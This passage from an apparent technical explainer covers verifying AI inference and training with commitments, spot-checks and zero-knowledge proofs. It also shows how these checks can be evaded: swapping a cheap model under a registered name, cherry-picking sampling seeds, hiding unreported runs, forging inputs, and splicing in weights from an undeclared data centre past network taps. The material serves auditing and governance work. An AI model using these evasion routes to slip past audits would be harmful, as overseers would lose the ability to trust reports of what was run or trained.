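With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.02$, this is less than 0.1%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% can accept a measured rate of up to 7% and conclude that the true rate is at most 9%. With 40,000 cases, the auditor can use $\delta = 0.01$ at the same confidence and conclude that the true rate is at most 7%.

The auditor can't reuse the test cases once a provider has seen them. The conclusion also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so it may not hold if customers ask different questions. All three ways of checking the computation have this limitation. An auditor who saw every weight and activation in the test runs, but nothing else, would have seen the insurer's tree get every case right.

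The repair doesn't work for the privacy scheme, because the provider has to choose its own training data. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their record, which would let the provider prove that it used no duplicates. They leave an efficient version to future work.

### From committed weights to a named product

A commitment doesn't prove that the committed weights belong to the model the customer paid for. Lim and Yong note that a company that both registers and runs a model needs an outside check on the model's identity. If the company commits to a cheap model and calls it the expensive one, every proof will pass. A full reveal has the same problem, since the company could hand over the cheap model's weights under the wrong name.

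Anyone can check an open model's commitment by recomputing it from the published weights, but for a secret model, someone with access has to inspect the model and vouch for the commitment. A better proof can't replace that person, because which model a product's name refers to depends on what the company promised.

The weights don't fully determine the output either. Lim and Yong's software hashes the main weight matrices and the scaling of the activations, but they say a registry must also fix the normalisation parameters, the version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the proving software. If the registry left out the rule for choosing tokens, a provider could run the right weights, always pick the second-best token and still prove that it had used the registered model.

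### Runs that nobody reports

A proof that the integer model gives a certain reply doesn't show that the service originally used that model to produce it. The provider might have used a faster floating-point version, then rerun the text through the integer model to make the proof. Lim and Yong state that such a replay is no evidence that the earlier run took place. A customer may not mind, because the proof still shows that the reply is the one the integer model would give. But an inspector who wants to know what a data centre was doing at a certain time learns very little from the proof.

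An accepted check also doesn't rule out other work on the same machines. The provider could run a second network on the prompt to profile the customer, or train a new model, without changing the proof for the original request.

An accurately reported run can still mislead if the provider chose it from several. Suppose a model that samples its tokens at random answers "yes" 10% of the time. A provider who wants a "yes" can try 20 random seeds and get at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The run that produced the "yes" is genuine, so it passes a full reveal, a spot-check and a zero-knowledge proof. The provider and verifier can prevent this by jointly fixing the seed before the run, as in ExpProof, and allowing only one run per request.

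Accepted checks cover only requests the verifier knows about. If a company shows an auditor 1,000 accepted proofs, the auditor can't tell from them whether the company did 1,000 runs or 1,001. Customers' records can reveal missing requests, but internal runs have no customer. To count those, the auditor needs physical evidence, such as measurements from the hardware or the network.

### Forged inputs and wrong answers

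A verifier can confirm that a computation used a particular input without knowing whether the input was true. Suppose the example network approves a loan when its output is above 8. An applicant whose real data are (1, 1) gets an output of 4 and should be refused. If someone enters (1, 2) instead, the output is 9, and the bank can use any of the three methods to prove that the network computed it correctly.

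A customer who typed a prompt can compare it with the one in the proof, but an auditor reviewing a stranger's application can't. A digital signature would help if the data came from an employer or a medical device, because the prover could show in zero knowledge that the source had signed the input. The auditor would then have to trust the source instead of the applicant, since no proof can show that an employer stated the right salary or that a camera was pointing at a real scene.

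An answer can be false or harmful even when the input is genuine and the computation is correct. For example, a language model that has learned a false date will repeat it. Proving a probe's score along with the answer shows that the score was computed correctly, but not that the probe measures what it is supposed to.

### Proving how a model was trained

The three equations of the example network don't show where its weights came from. Training could have produced them, or someone could have typed them in. The same is true of a large model, so a company could prove every answer without revealing that it had trained on data it had no right to use.

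A proof of training would have to cover every update to the weights. Each update involves running the network forwards, working backwards to find how each weight affects the error, and then changing every weight. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds per update for an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 updates would take 102 days. Another earlier system took about 100 hours to prove privacy-preserving training of a model with 41,000 parameters.

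zkLLMPoT, by Liang, Guo and colleagues, avoids this work by not proving the updates. It proves only how well the finished model performs, although its full name calls it a "proof of training". The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and an acceptable range. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, as Luck and colleagues recommend, so the trainer can't fit the model to the test. The test covers only the model's behaviour on the chosen texts. It can support a company's claim that it adapted its model to medical writing, because the model should predict such writing well, but it can't show which texts the company used or how many updates it made. An unusually good score on one text suggests that the model saw it in training, but an ordinary score doesn't prove that it didn't.

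For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they report 131 seconds. Verification takes under half a second in every case. They calculated these times by measuring individual operations on artificial numbers of the right size and adding up the results for each model, rather than by timing complete proofs, and they estimated some of the figures from fitted curves. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the trainer does that only once.

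A short test text also limits what the auditor can conclude. If each of the 10,000 cases in the accuracy calculation needed its own 512-token proof, the proofs would take nearly five days even for the fastest of the four models.

### Watching a training run from outside

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes combining three kinds of evidence to check the training itself and establish that it physically happened. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the procedure. During training, it commits to six tables of activations per layer at every step. Meanwhile, devices the auditor has attached to the network cables between servers hash the messages passing through.

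The auditor later picks some steps at random. For each one, the trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves in zero knowledge that the selected values agree with the commitments and the recorded messages. The trainer produces all the evidence except the recordings from the network taps, so without the taps it could write a consistent record of a run that never took place. The auditor can also use the taps to detect extra steps, by counting the exchanges between servers that each step causes.

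Random checks easily catch large deviations. If a trainer uses twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps use data outside the commitment, and seven random openings have a more than 99% chance of exposing this. With 4,605 sampled entries per table, the check has about a $10^{-20}$ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of a table. But like any sampled check, it will probably miss a single wrong entry.

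Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that comes from making the processors add numbers in a fixed order so the trainer can repeat any step exactly. They measured this part on a seven-billion-parameter model, where it added 1.6% to 8.2%. The proving costs are projections. A proof of one whole step would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000, even with sampling inside the step. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget they assume.

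Nobody has built the design that their title calls "possible". They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge, which nobody has yet done for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. The auditor would also have to tell fraud from accidental hardware errors, and they expect hundreds of these errors in a run of this size.

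Better proofs could solve some of these problems, but they can't make the taps trustworthy. The taps don't capture messages between processors inside the same server. The security analysis also assumes that nobody has tampered with a tap and that whoever controls it isn't working with the trainer. Those assumptions depend on seals, inspections and agreement about who may enter the building.

A trainer could also use machines that have no taps. It could train a different model in an undeclared data centre, copy that model's weights into the declared run at a single step and compute every later step correctly. Only that one step would be false, and an auditor who samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps has a 1% chance of picking it. Finding the undeclared data centre would be far more effective, but would require inspectors with records of chip sales and electricity use.
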